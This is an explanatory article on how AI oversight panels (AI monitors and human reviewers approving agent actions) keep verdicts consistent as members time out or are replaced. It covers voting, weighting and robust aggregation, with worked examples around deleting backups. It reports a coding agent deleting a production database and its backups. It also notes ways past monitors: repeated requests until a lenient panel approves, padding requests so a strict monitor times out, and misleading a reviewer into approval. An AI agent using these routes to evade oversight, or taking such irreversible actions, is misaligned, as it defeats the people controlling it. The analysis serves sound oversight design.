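# Consistent verdicts from AI oversight panels whose membership changes

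## What an oversight panel is and what it means for its verdicts to be consistent

An oversight panel is a group of judges that decides what an AI system may do. Its members can be AI models, people or a mixture. Each member judges the same case, and a rule combines their judgements into one verdict. The system under review is usually an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it, often with the work spread over several people and layers. An oversight panel does the same job, except that AI models may hold some or all of the votes.

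The membership of such a panel changes often. A model takes too long to answer, a reviewer's shift ends, or a supplier replaces one model version with another. The same request can then get different answers on Monday and Tuesday. The relevant research comes from distributed computing, voting theory, online learning and psychometrics, and much of it concerns computers, electorates or exam markers rather than AI monitors.

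### One request, five judges

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's storage servers. A disk is nearly full, so the operator has told the agent to free some space, and the agent asks permission to delete forty backup files, all more than ninety days old. Four AI monitors (A, B, C and D) and one human reviewer receive the request. The deletion goes ahead if at least three of the five approve.

A and B approve because the files are past the company's retention period. C refuses because nobody has checked that the newer backups can be restored. D also refuses, because "free some space" does not clearly cover backups. The human reviewer approves, making the vote three to two, and the agent deletes the files. If the request had arrived an hour later, after the reviewer went home, A, B, C and D would have voted the same way, but the vote would have been two to two and the files would still exist.

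Deleting backups is quick and hard to undo, so it is a natural action for a panel to review. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds. The OECD's incident-monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports a 30-hour outage. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS's Jer Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because the hosting company's interface let one call wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation. Veeam's *Four-Eyes Authorization* describes a backup software setting that requires a second administrator to approve the deletion of backup files. The administrator who requested the deletion can reject the request but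 cannot approve it.

### What goes in and what comes out

Each member needs the case itself (here, the exact deletion command), some evidence about it, and a rubric, which is the written standard for approving or refusing. Existing systems differ a good deal in the evidence they provide. In the coding tool Codex, a separate reviewer agent can act as a panel of one, replacing the human who would otherwise approve risky actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer sees the exact request and a compact transcript of messages and relevant tool calls, applies a written policy, and does not see the main agent's hidden reasoning. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, uses an AI judge that reads the task and the agent's final reply but not the record of tool calls. If the backup panel had one judge of each kind, the first could see that the agent had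 never tried a restore, while the second would know this only if the agent's reply mentioned it.

Some judges also gather evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) models such a judge as a loop. The judge starts in a state s₀ that holds the case and its context. At step t it picks a check aₜ from a policy π(· | sₜ), receives a result oₜ, and updates its state to sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). When the checks end at step T, it forms the verdict ŷ = g(s_T). Because π can be random, the same monitor might open the retention policy on one run and the restore log on another, and vote differently on an identical request even if the panel's membership has not changed.

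A panel member's output can contain very little information. The judge in *AgentAbstain* returns a yes-or-no flag and a one-sentence reason, which the researchers keep for auditing. A score carries more information than a vote. The judge in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) returns a risk score and an estimate of its own uncertainty. If either number passes its threshold, the request goes to a human security officer.

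Panel members can agree on a verdict but disagree on the reasons for it, as C and D do about the backups, so reasons need to be considered separately. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a protocol that does this for groups of language-model agents. The protocol first checks whether enough verdicts match, and aborts if they don't. It then tests whether the reasons behind the matching verdicts are also similar. If they aren't, it can still issue the verdict alone, as long as one verdict has a clear lead.

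At the panel's end there is a single output. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents under a permission policy, writes the decision as a function

D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY},

where T stands for the tools, A for the arguments of the call, Σ for the current state of the system and P for the policy in force. The middle outcome leaves room for a confirmation step. Nothing in this function depends on who is judging. A panel's verdict has an extra argument, and one could write it as v = F(x, r, M), where x is the case with its evidence, r is the rubric, and M is the set of members who answered, each in the version it had that day. Most of the trouble with consistency comes from the dependence of v on M.

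A panel also needs a rule for when its verdict binds the agent. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) argues that adding a reviewer settles little until someone decides when the reviewer's recommendation can overrule the agent. In its experiments with two models on synthetic tasks, an explicit menu of actions stopped one model from turning right decisions into wrong ones, but that model then also passed up useful corrections. Under the backup panel's rule, the agent cannot delete anything without an approval.

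### How the membership changes

An *absence* occurs when a member stays on the panel but gives no usable vote in a round, which is one occasion on which the panel judges a case. For example, Monitor B might time out, or the human reviewer might be asleep. A missing vote does not show what the member thinks of the case, and systems treat it differently. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Veeam's software rejects a request that nobody answers within a set period, seven days by default.

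In a *replacement*, one member leaves permanently and another takes its place. If the replacement is announced in advance, the panel has time to prepare. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-5 on 11 December and recommended gpt-6.1-sol in its place. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns force a faster timeline, but preview models may be retired with as little as two weeks' notice. It advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs before they switch. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for human members, in teams that guard access to backup vaults. An administrator can request a change to the team, but the change takes effect only if the team approves it.

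The difficult case is a model that its supplier changes without changing its name. On 17 October 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek put a new version of its model behind the name deepseek-flash. DeepSeek's *Change Log* records the update, but customers' software that kept calling that name got a different model. An earlier update, on 31 July, kept the architecture and size of deepseek-v4-flash and changed only its post-training. This later stage of training shapes how a model responds, and may well be the part that matters most for a judge.

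A platform that resells models can produce the same effect. Databricks lists Gemini 3.6 Flash for retirement on 19 November 2026 and will redirect calls for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash from that date. It allows this only when the new model costs the same and is backwards compatible. A new model can meet both conditions and still judge a deletion request differently from the old one.

If monitor A on the backup panel runs on deepseek-flash, A is a different judge in November than in September, even though the panel's records list the same five names for both months. This counts as a replacement like any other, except that nobody responsible for the panel decided on it, and perhaps nobody noticed.

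### Five senses of "consistent"

People who ask for consistent verdicts may want any of five things, and a panel can have some of them without the others.

*Agreement* means that everyone who acts on a verdict sees the same verdict. Suppose two servers count the votes separately and the human's late approval reaches only one of them. The storage system then records "approve" while the audit log records "refuse". The panel has failed at agreement, whichever answer was better.

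*Finality* means that a change of members alone does not undo a settled verdict. It fails if the panel refuses the deletion on Monday, but on Tuesday a new model replaces monitor C and the software restarts, recounts the votes, and turns the refusal into an approval. Reopening the request after somebody has tested the newer backups would not violate finality, because the evidence would have changed.

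*Reproducibility* means that another panel would give the same case the same verdict. The backup panel example fails this test because the daytime panel approves the forty deletions and the evening panel, without its human, does not. Researchers can measure reproducibility directly by giving identical cases to several panels. Poor reproducibility is also a security risk, because an agent that can ask again may eventually reach a lenient panel. If each new panel had an independent 20% chance of approving a bad request, the probability of at least one approval in three attempts would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Real panels share members and habits, so their chances are not independent and the true figure would probably be lower. Codex limits retries by stopping the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews.

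*Stability* means that the panel's standard does not change over time. Suppose that in March the panel refuses any deletion without a restore test, but by November, after several members have been replaced, it approves such requests under the same rubric. Verdicts can be reproducible on any given day and still be unstable in this way, because all the available panels can drift together.

*Coherence* means that verdicts on related questions do not contradict each other. For example, the panel is incoherent if it approves deleting all forty files but, on a separate request, refuses to delete one of them. No single standard could produce both verdicts, even if each is final and undisputed.

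Different mechanisms support each sense of consistency. Some use a *quorum*, the number or set of members who must participate or approve before a verdict counts. Others use *epochs*, periods in which the membership, weights and rules are frozen under a version number, and others use *anchor cases*, fixed cases with trusted labels that members judge repeatedly.

| Sense | What mainly serves it |
|---|---|
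| Agreement | Agreement protocols and quorums |
| Finality | Quorums, and a handover that carries settled verdicts into the next epoch |
| Reproducibility | Rules for combining votes when some are missing; weights based on track record |
| Stability | Anchor cases, judged before and after a replacement |
| Coherence | A record of earlier verdicts that members consult |

### Why a consistent panel can still be wrong

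A panel that approves everything is close to perfectly consistent, but it protects nothing. Everyone sees the same verdict, no later member reverses it, any other panel of the same kind would repeat it, and the standard never changes. The panel can fail only on coherence, and only if someone submits opposed requests, such as one to delete the forty files and another to lock them against deletion.

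Ordinary traffic would barely expose a reviewer that approved everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex reviewer. Of 10,000 agent actions, 720 went to review, and the reviewer approved 713. A reviewer that approved everything would have given the same answer on 99% of those reviewed. The two would differ much more on dangerous actions. The Codex reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, which include irreversible operations, while the indiscriminate reviewer would have denied none. That denial rate comes from OpenAI's test of its own product on constructed cases, and Trębacz and colleagues also found, in attacks they staged, that the reviewer could be misled into approving commands. Still, the results illustrate why a high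 rate of agreement on everyday requests is weak evidence of good judgement.

Disagreement between panels is more informative about their errors than agreement is. Suppose every case has one right answer, and two panels give different answers on a share d of cases. At least one panel is wrong on each of those cases, so their error rates satisfy e₁ + e₂ ≥ d, and at least one panel errs on d/2 of all cases or more. We can draw this conclusion without knowing the right answers. But a low d does not show that the error rates are low, because two panels that always agree could both be right every time or both be wrong every time.

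In distributed computing, a protocol has *safety* if it never issues two contradictory verdicts on one case. The term can mislead here, because it covers agreement and finality but not whether the verdict is good. A protocol has *liveness* if a verdict eventually arrives. Liveness is a separate requirement because a panel that never answered would still satisfy safety.

The same field deals mostly with *faulty* members, which may vote arbitrarily or tell different parties different things. If an attacker has taken over monitor D, it might report "approve" to the storage system and "refuse" to the audit log. A *mistaken* member follows the procedure but judges the case wrongly. Monitor A, for example, checks the age of the files but not whether a newer copy works, and honestly reports "approve" to everyone. Defences against faulty members do little about mistaken ones. In *Certifiable Semantic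 Agreement Among LLM Agents*, a panel that must tolerate up to f faulty members needs at least 2f + 1 matching verdicts. With ten members and f = 2, that means five verdicts, at least three of them from members that are not faulty, but all three of those members can be mistaken. Five honest monitors that skip the restore log can form a valid quorum for deleting the only backup that works.

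## Combining members' judgements when some are missing

When all five members of the backup panel vote, requiring three approvals to pass a request has the same effect as requiring three refusals to block it. The two rules give different results for the evening panel's two-to-two split. The panel keeps the files under the first rule, because two approvals are too few to pass the request, but deletes them under the second, because two refusals are too few to block it.

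If all n members vote, requiring q approvals is equivalent to letting n − q + 1 refusals block approval. When some members are absent, a missing vote has the same effect as a refusal under the first rule and as an approval under the second.

### Majority, supermajority and veto

A panel can require a majority of its seats or a majority of the votes cast. With a majority of seats, approval on a five-member panel always takes three votes, so each absence makes approval harder. A majority of votes cast leaves missing members out of the count, but if one of the five is absent, the remaining four can tie.

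Ties are common among real AI judges. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to pass or fail individual assertions. The Gemini and Claude judges both failed the assertion in 36.5% of cases and disagreed in 22.1%. Without the GPT judge, those disagreements would be ties, and the pass rate would be 41.4% if ties fail or 63.5% if ties pass. The pass rate also depends on which judge is missing. If ties fail, it is 41.4% without GPT and 52.8% without Gemini, because the GPT and Claude judges both passed the assertion in 52.8% of cases.

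A supermajority requirement makes approval harder when members are absent. If the backup panel required four approvals from its five seats, then with one absence all four remaining members would have to approve, and with two approval would be impossible. Under a veto rule, absences can only make the panel more lenient. If a single refusal blocks the deletion, either C or D can stop it alone, but a member who times out loses that power.

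*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how missing votes affect all three rules. Fourteen language models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The study used the panel's verdicts to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and compared the estimates with human labels for six of the models. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs were unusable, an average of more than one missing vote per case on a panel of fourteen. Requiring eight "valid" votes produced estimates that were off by up to 14.8 percentage points.

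Many of the missing votes had been cast, but the software couldn't read them. A judge had written "incorrect" instead of "invalid", or had given a range of line numbers in a slightly different form. After the researchers repaired such mismatches, 3.5% of votes were still missing and the largest error fell to 4.8 points. So when a vote is missing, the first step is probably to check whether the member cast one.

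Jain and colleagues got their best voting result from a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if four of the fourteen members vote "invalid". Missing votes hardly affected it, and its largest error after the repairs was 2.8 points. A supermajority of ten "valid" votes did slightly worse, although the two rules are nearly the same when all members vote. The supermajority rule counts every missing vote as "invalid", but only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

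That last figure is a reason for caution about vetoes on an oversight panel. Treating silence as approval is almost always right when almost everything is valid, but an attacker can choose the cases, and might pad a bad request until the monitor most likely to refuse it times out. The minority veto also caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority, and the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the right number.

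### Means and medians

Some panels combine scores instead of votes. Suppose each member gives a risk score from 0 to 10 and the panel refuses if the combined score is 5 or more. If member j is absent from a panel of n, the mean changes by (x̄ − xⱼ)/(n − 1), where x̄ is the full panel's mean and xⱼ is the missing score. The change is therefore largest when the missing score is furthest from the mean. With scores of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 10, the mean is 5.2 and the panel refuses. Without the member who gave 10, the mean is 4.0 and the panel approves. The median is 4 with or without that member, so a panel using the median would approve in both cases.

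The median protects a panel against the absence of one eccentric member, but when the panel is split into two camps, a single absence can move the median a long way. With scores of 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, the median is 6 and the panel refuses. Without the 8, the median falls to 4, halfway between 2 and 6, and the panel approves. The mean leads to approval both times, at 4.8 and then 4.0.

### Weighting votes by the odds of being right

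Members differ in how often they are right, and a panel can give the better ones more say. Let pᵢ be the probability that member i is right, and write its vote xᵢ as +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The panel approves if

Σ wᵢxᵢ > 0, where wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

The weight of each member's vote is the logarithm of the odds that the member is right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving that no other rule has a lower probability of error. The proof assumes that members' votes are independent given the right answer, that approval and refusal are equally likely to be right before anyone votes, and that the panel knows each member's probability of being right, pᵢ.

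The formula follows from those assumptions. An approval from member i is pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely if approval is right as if refusal is right. Because the votes are independent, these ratios multiply across members, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If approval and refusal aren't equally likely to be right before the vote, the panel adds the logarithm of the starting odds that approval is right.

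Suppose a panel has five members who are right with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. Using natural logarithms, their weights are 2.20, 0.85, 0.85, 0.41 and 0.41. If the strongest member approves and the other four refuse, refusal wins by 2.51 to 2.20. If one of the two weakest members is missing, approval wins by 2.20 to 2.10, even though the remaining members still refuse by three to one.

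The rule is working as it should here. With all five votes, refusal has a 58% chance of being right, and with the four remaining votes, approval has a 52% chance. Both results are close to even, so one missing vote was enough to change the verdict. Reporting the margin along with the verdict would make this obvious. If the panel also required strong evidence before an irreversible action (say, nine-to-one odds in favour of approval), it would not delete anything with either four or five votes.

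Such flips are also rare for this panel, because losing a 0.6 member can change the verdict only when all four other members oppose the strongest one, which happens in 3.1% of cases. Across all combinations of judgements, the full panel is right 90.5% of the time, and 90.0% of the time without one of its weakest members. Without its strongest member, it is right only 74.2% of the time if it breaks ties at random. An unweighted majority of all five is right 84.4% of the time.

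Each member's weight depends only on that member's own accuracy, so when a member is absent, the panel can leave out its term and the rule is still the best one for the remaining votes. This holds only if the absence is unrelated to the case. For example, if a monitor mostly times out on long, complicated commands, a timeout is itself evidence about the command.

In practice the panel has to estimate the probabilities, and Berend and Kontorovich show that no single rule is then best for every possible set of true values. If the panel plugs in each member's past success rate, a member who got all twenty test cases right receives an infinite weight. With short records, the panel can instead use the success rate minus one half as the weight, but then it can't take full advantage of one excellent member. In the worked example, approval would win with everybody present if the strongest member's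 true rate were above 92.5% instead of 90%. After 100 labelled cases, the standard error on a 90% success rate is three percentage points, so 100 cases are too few to settle which verdict the formula favours. Learning the weights while members come and go is harder still.

Independence is the least realistic of the assumptions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges depend on one another, and concluded that majority voting does not reliably improve accuracy. If the four refusing members tend to make the same mistakes, their refusals should together count for less than 2.51, and the strongest member's verdict should perhaps prevail even when every member is present.

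A single probability per member also hides the difference in weight between approvals and refusals, which matters when members are absent. Jain and colleagues found that most of their judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Taking 96% and 25% as round figures, an approval multiplies the odds of validity by only 0.96/0.75, or 1.28, while a refusal multiplies the odds of invalidity by 0.25/0.04, or 6.25. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.25 and 1.83, so one refusal outweighs seven approvals. If the fourteen judges were independent and 92.5% of feedback were valid, three refusals would be enough to reject, which is close to the four that worked best in the experiment. This difference in weight may also explain why the veto worked well when judges were absent, since mistaking a missing verdict for an approval adds very little false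 evidence, far less than mistaking it for a refusal.

### What to do with an empty seat

Leaving out an absent member's vote is the natural choice for a panel with log-odds weights, and it requires no guess about how that member would have voted. However, the verdict then depends on who is present, as in the worked example.

Counting a missing vote as a refusal, much as Veeam's software treats an unanswered request, suits actions that nobody can undo. But refusing is not always cautious. If an agent asks to revoke a leaked password, a refusal leaves the password working. This rule also lets a faulty member block the agent's work by staying silent.

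Another option is to fill in the vote from the member's past behaviour. The crude way is to use the member's usual answer, which on ordinary traffic is nearly always approval, as it was for the Codex reviewer. A better way is to predict the vote from similar cases, or from how the member tends to vote when the other members split in a particular way. Neither adds evidence about the case, because the absent member hasn't looked at it. At best, the panel learns what its full membership would have said, which may help reproducibility but can't make up for the missing judgement. In the worked example, the other four votes imply a 49.5% chance that the absent 0.6 member would have refused and so reversed the verdict, which makes a filled-in vote little better than a guess.

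A substitute, whether a person or a model, does look at the case, but its vote should be weighted by its own accuracy, not that of the member it replaces. Suppose a member with accuracy 0.6 stands in for the absent member with accuracy 0.9. If the substitute's weight matches its own accuracy, the panel is correct 76.2% of the time, up from 74.2% with the seat empty. If it inherits the absent member's weight of 2.20, the panel is correct only 66.2% of the time.

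The panel can also escalate by passing the case to someone with more authority or waiting for the missing member. Escalating at every absence would take a lot of time and work, but the panel can first check whether any vote from the absent member would change the result. If none would, it can issue the verdict straight away. In the worked panel, a missing 0.6 member could change the verdict in about 6% of cases. A missing 0.9 member could change it in 81%, so the panel might as well wait. Escalation also needs somebody to receive the case, and in the evening that person may be the absent member. The minimum number of members needed for a valid verdict is a separate decision.

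### More than two possible verdicts

So far the panel has had only two possible verdicts, and in that setting a majority of votes cast works well as members come and go. Voting theorists consider two properties when they study a changing electorate. *Reinforcement* means that if two separate groups reach the same verdict, the merged group reaches it too. *Participation* means that a voter never gets a worse result by voting than by staying away. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) point out in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that when there are only two options, simple rules can satisfy virtually every desirable property.

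Even with only two possible verdicts, a carelessly written rule can fail. Suppose a day shift and a night shift have five members each, and each shift needs three approvals to pass a request. If each shift gives two approvals, both refuse. But if the software then pools the tallies and still requires only three approvals, the request passes with four. This violates reinforcement, and an agent can exploit it by repeating a request to collect approvals across shifts.

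When there is a third outcome, such as the confirmation step in Agentao, members can rank the outcomes and the panel can compare them in pairs. An outcome that beats each of the others by a majority is a *Condorcet winner*. There may not be one, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A Condorcet rule picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. *Maximin*, for example, is a Condorcet rule that picks the outcome whose worst pairwise result is least bad.

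The following five members use maximin, and their panel resolves ties by asking a human.

| Shift | Member | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Day | P | ask, deny, allow |
| Day | Q | deny, allow, ask |
| Day | R | allow, ask, deny |
| Evening | S | ask, allow, deny |
| Evening | T | allow, ask, deny |

On the day shift, "ask" beats "deny", "deny" beats "allow" and "allow" beats "ask", each by two to one. The three options therefore tie, and the panel asks a human. On the evening shift, "ask" and "allow" tie and both beat "deny", so that panel also asks a human. With all five members together, "allow" beats both "ask" and "deny" by three to two, so the merged panel lets the agent go ahead without the human check that each shift's panel had chosen.

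Brandt and colleagues prove that with three options and at least eight voters, no Condorcet rule satisfies reinforcement. With up to seven voters, certain refinements of maximin, which handle ties differently from the example, do satisfy it. Participation is easier to satisfy with three options, since maximin with a fixed order for breaking ties does so. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) reports that no Condorcet rule satisfies participation with four or more options and twelve or more voters. For four options and at most eleven voters, a suitable rule exists, but it is a look-up table derived from a logic solver's output and would be hard to explain to an auditor.

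These are theorems about elections, and they matter less for a panel of five than for one of fifty. Rules that add up points from each member's ranking do satisfy reinforcement and participation, because merging two groups adds their totals. But they sometimes reject an outcome that a majority prefers to every other. With allow, ask and deny, the circle in the example formed only because member Q ranked asking a human last. Such circles cannot form if every member treats asking as the middle course and never ranks it last.

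When judges have more than two verdicts to choose from, a majority vote can also lose information. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested a panel of three AI judges on fact-checking, with each claim to be labelled as supported, refuted, lacking evidence, or facing conflicting evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. The dataset labelled the claim "conflicting", but the panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

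The panel made this kind of mistake on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. Xu had complete votes for 27 of them. In 14, all three judges had chosen the same wrong side. In the other 13, one judge had flagged the conflict instead of taking a side, but was outvoted two to one. Almost half of the errors therefore came from how the panel combined its votes.

Xu also tried a rule that returns "conflicting" if any judge does. The error rate on conflicting claims fell from 18.7% to 10.0%, but accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 67%. This rule gives each judge a veto, so it works only when the dissenting judge is present. Majority voting might have done better on those 13 claims with a member missing. If one of the two judges in the majority had timed out, the vote would have tied, and Xu's panel resolves ties as "conflicting".

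The 13 cases are a small sample, and Xu did not complete a planned human check of the dataset's labels. Still, the pattern is relevant to the backup panel. Monitor C's refusal includes the fact that nobody has tested the newer backups, which is lost if the panel only counts votes. A panel could keep the majority rule for most cases and send a case to a human whenever a minority member reports a defined kind of problem.

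### When a member's score is corrupted

The members in these examples are at worst mistaken, but averaging gives little protection against faulty ones. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) study panels of AI judges that score a response on several attributes at once, such as helpfulness and correctness. Each judge's output is a point yᵢ in a space with one dimension per attribute. If judge i gives a corrupted score with probability αᵢ, and its corrupted scores average μᵢ when the truth is y*, the mean of N judges is off by (1/N) Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y*). Adding judges doesn't remove this error if the same share of them is corrupted.

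Their method, RoPoLL, replaces the mean with the *geometric median*, the point whose total distance from all the judges' points is smallest:

ŷ = arg min over z of Σ ‖z − yᵢ‖.

The software finds the geometric median by starting at the mean. It weights each judge by one over its distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. A judge far from the others loses influence at each pass. Taking the median of each attribute separately would miss some corruption. If the true scores are (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5 and a faulty judge returns (0, 5), each number is a possible score, but the combination is far from everyone else's. For a single risk score, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

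The method works only if fewer than half of the scores are corrupted. If a share α of the scores is corrupted and the rest lie within r of the truth, the geometric median lies within r(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α) of the truth. The multiplier on r is 1.15 when a third of the scores are corrupted and 1.74 at 45%, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half. A panel of three can therefore tolerate one corrupted judge.

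A panel of three loses this tolerance when one judge is missing. Every point on the line between the two remaining scores then has the same total distance to them, and the software, which starts at the mean, stays there, so the robust method returns a plain average. To tolerate f corrupted members while a others are absent, a panel needs at least 2f + 1 + a members, which means four members to tolerate one corrupted and one absent.

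Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three open-weight models on three datasets, replacing up to half of the individual scores with corrupted ones. The benefit depended heavily on the type of corruption:

- When 30% of scores became random combinations of the lowest and highest marks, RoPoLL's typical error for one panel was 1.18, against about 1.45 for the mean.
- When the corrupted scores were all zeros or mirror images of the truth, the two methods stayed within about 0.3 of each other.
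- When the corrupted scores were enormous, the mean's error reached 4,951 in one test, against 9.2 for RoPoLL.

The last result is less impressive than it looks, because a panel that rejected any score outside the permitted range would discard nearly all of those values before averaging. On uncorrupted scores, RoPoLL's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, so the protection sacrifices little accuracy. But it protects only against a faulty minority. The theory assumes that uncorrupted judges are right on average, and a panel of agreeable judges like those that Jain and colleagues tested would still produce a wrong median.

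Software can also turn a missing score into a false one. In this study, the program that read the judges' answers recorded each unreadable answer as a row of zeros, which happened to 33% of the smallest model's answers on one multilingual dataset. A zero for helpfulness is a harsh verdict, but a zero on a risk scale would mean that the action is perfectly safe. A panel should record missing scores as missing so that a timeout can't count as approval.

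### Discussion before the vote

Members can also talk before they vote, which gives a lone dissenter a chance to explain. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three small models from different companies in a simulated chat room. Each model first answered alone, then the three exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree.

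Discussion among three models gave better results than averaging their initial answers on several tasks. When the models estimated the number of disks in a jar, discussion lowered the average squared error, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.195 to 0.164. The ratings they agreed on for 100 conference papers were closer to the human accept-or-reject decisions than their averaged ratings. Pooled group forecasts were more accurate than pooled individual forecasts for 31 of 44 World Cup outcomes, and the researchers could not distinguish the group forecasts' overall accuracy from a betting market's.

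Discussion among three copies of the same model brought no improvement in either the jar or the paper-review task. A panel might therefore lose the benefit of discussion if it replaces an absent member with another copy of a model already present. The best single model also beat the mixed group in all three tasks, but nobody could have known in advance that it would be Google's for the jars and the football and Anthropic's for the papers. The study tested one generation of small models, always in groups of three, so it doesn't show what happens when a member drops out halfway through.

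Discussion also makes the votes less independent. When the models rated the papers again in private, they reproduced the agreed rating exactly for 82 of the 100. Three such votes are close to one vote repeated three times, so log-odds weights that treat them as independent would make the panel far too confident. A panel that wants both discussion and independent votes can record each member's vote before the discussion starts. If a member then drops out, the panel has that member's own judgement of the case and doesn't need to guess it.

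## How often a different panel reaches a different verdict

The backup panel allows the deletion by day and blocks it in the evening, but one case can't show how common such reversals are. Their frequency depends mostly on how divided the possible members are about each case, and less on the panel's size.

### Two panels drawn from one pool

Suppose a company has a large pool of monitors and reviewers, and a share p of the pool would approve a particular request. Software picks n members at random, where n is odd, and takes a majority vote. The panel approves with probability

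P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j approvers from n members. A second panel, picked separately, approves with the same probability. The two panels disagree if the first approves and the second refuses, or the other way round, so the probability of disagreement is 2P(1 − P).

| Share of the pool that would approve | One judge | Panel of 5 | Panel of 9 |
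|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 39% |
| 70% | 42% | 27% | 18% |
| 80% | 32% | 11% | 4% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |

If nine in ten members of the pool would approve, two panels of five almost always reach the same verdict. If only six in ten would approve, two single judges disagree 48% of the time, two panels of nine disagree 39% of the time, and two panels of 51 still disagree about 14% of the time.

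Panels disagree mostly on contested requests. Suppose 99% of the pool would approve each of 95 requests out of every 100, and 60% would approve each of the other five. Two panels of five would disagree on about 2% of all requests, almost all of them among the contested five. A reproducibility figure measured on everyday traffic therefore depends more on the share of contested requests in that traffic than on the panel.

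An attacker has a strong incentive to submit requests that divide the pool. If 40% of the pool would approve a harmful request, a panel of five has a 32% chance of approving it on the first attempt alone.

Replacing one member changes the verdict less often than drawing a whole new panel. On a panel of five, the verdict changes only if the other four members split two to two and the old and new members disagree. The probability of this is 12p³(1 − p)³, which is 17% at p = 0.6 and 0.9% at p = 0.9. For a case that divides the pool six to four (p = 0.6), a single replacement changes the verdict about two-fifths as often as replacing all five members.

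All of this assumes the software draws members independently from a large pool. Real panels often reserve a seat for a human or for a particular supplier's model, and then p differs from seat to seat.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice tested how often two committees disagree about the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to both. The committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

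Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the test at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. Each paper went to two sets of reviewers under different chairs, and nobody told the committees about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. That is about a third less than the 35.1% expected if they had accepted each paper at random with probability P = 0.227, the average acceptance rate (2P(1 − P) = 35.1%).

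Half of the acceptances in 2021 (50.6%) would have become rejections under the other committee, but only 14.9% of the rejections would have become acceptances. Both figures follow from the disagreement rate. If two panels each give a certain verdict in a share a of cases and disagree on a share d of all cases, then only the first panel gives that verdict in about half of the disagreements. The second panel would therefore reverse about d/(2a) of the first panel's verdicts of that kind. This is 0.230/(2 × 0.227), or 51%, for acceptances and 0.230/(2 × 0.773), or 15%, for rejections.

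At a given rate of disagreement, the rarer a verdict is, the less often a second panel can repeat it. When the committees picked papers for talks and other special attention, one chose 29 and the other 25, with three in common. They disagreed on only 48 of the 882 papers, but those 48 made up 89% of their 54 selections. Similarly, one committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, with three in common.

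This matters for oversight panels because they rarely deny actions. In OpenAI's snapshot, the Codex reviewer denied 7 of the 720 actions it reviewed. If a second reviewer denied equally often and disagreed with the first on just 1% of actions, it would approve about half of what the first had denied. An operator could accurately report 99% agreement without revealing that the reviewers disagreed on so many of the denials.

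Area chairs could mark a paper as borderline when they recommended a decision. If disagreements over these papers count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%, so chairs had recognised about 30% of the disputed papers as borderline. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. A small group can be unanimous by luck. Three members drawn from an evenly divided pool all vote the same way a quarter of the time, so a panel can't always tell from its own votes that a case is contested.

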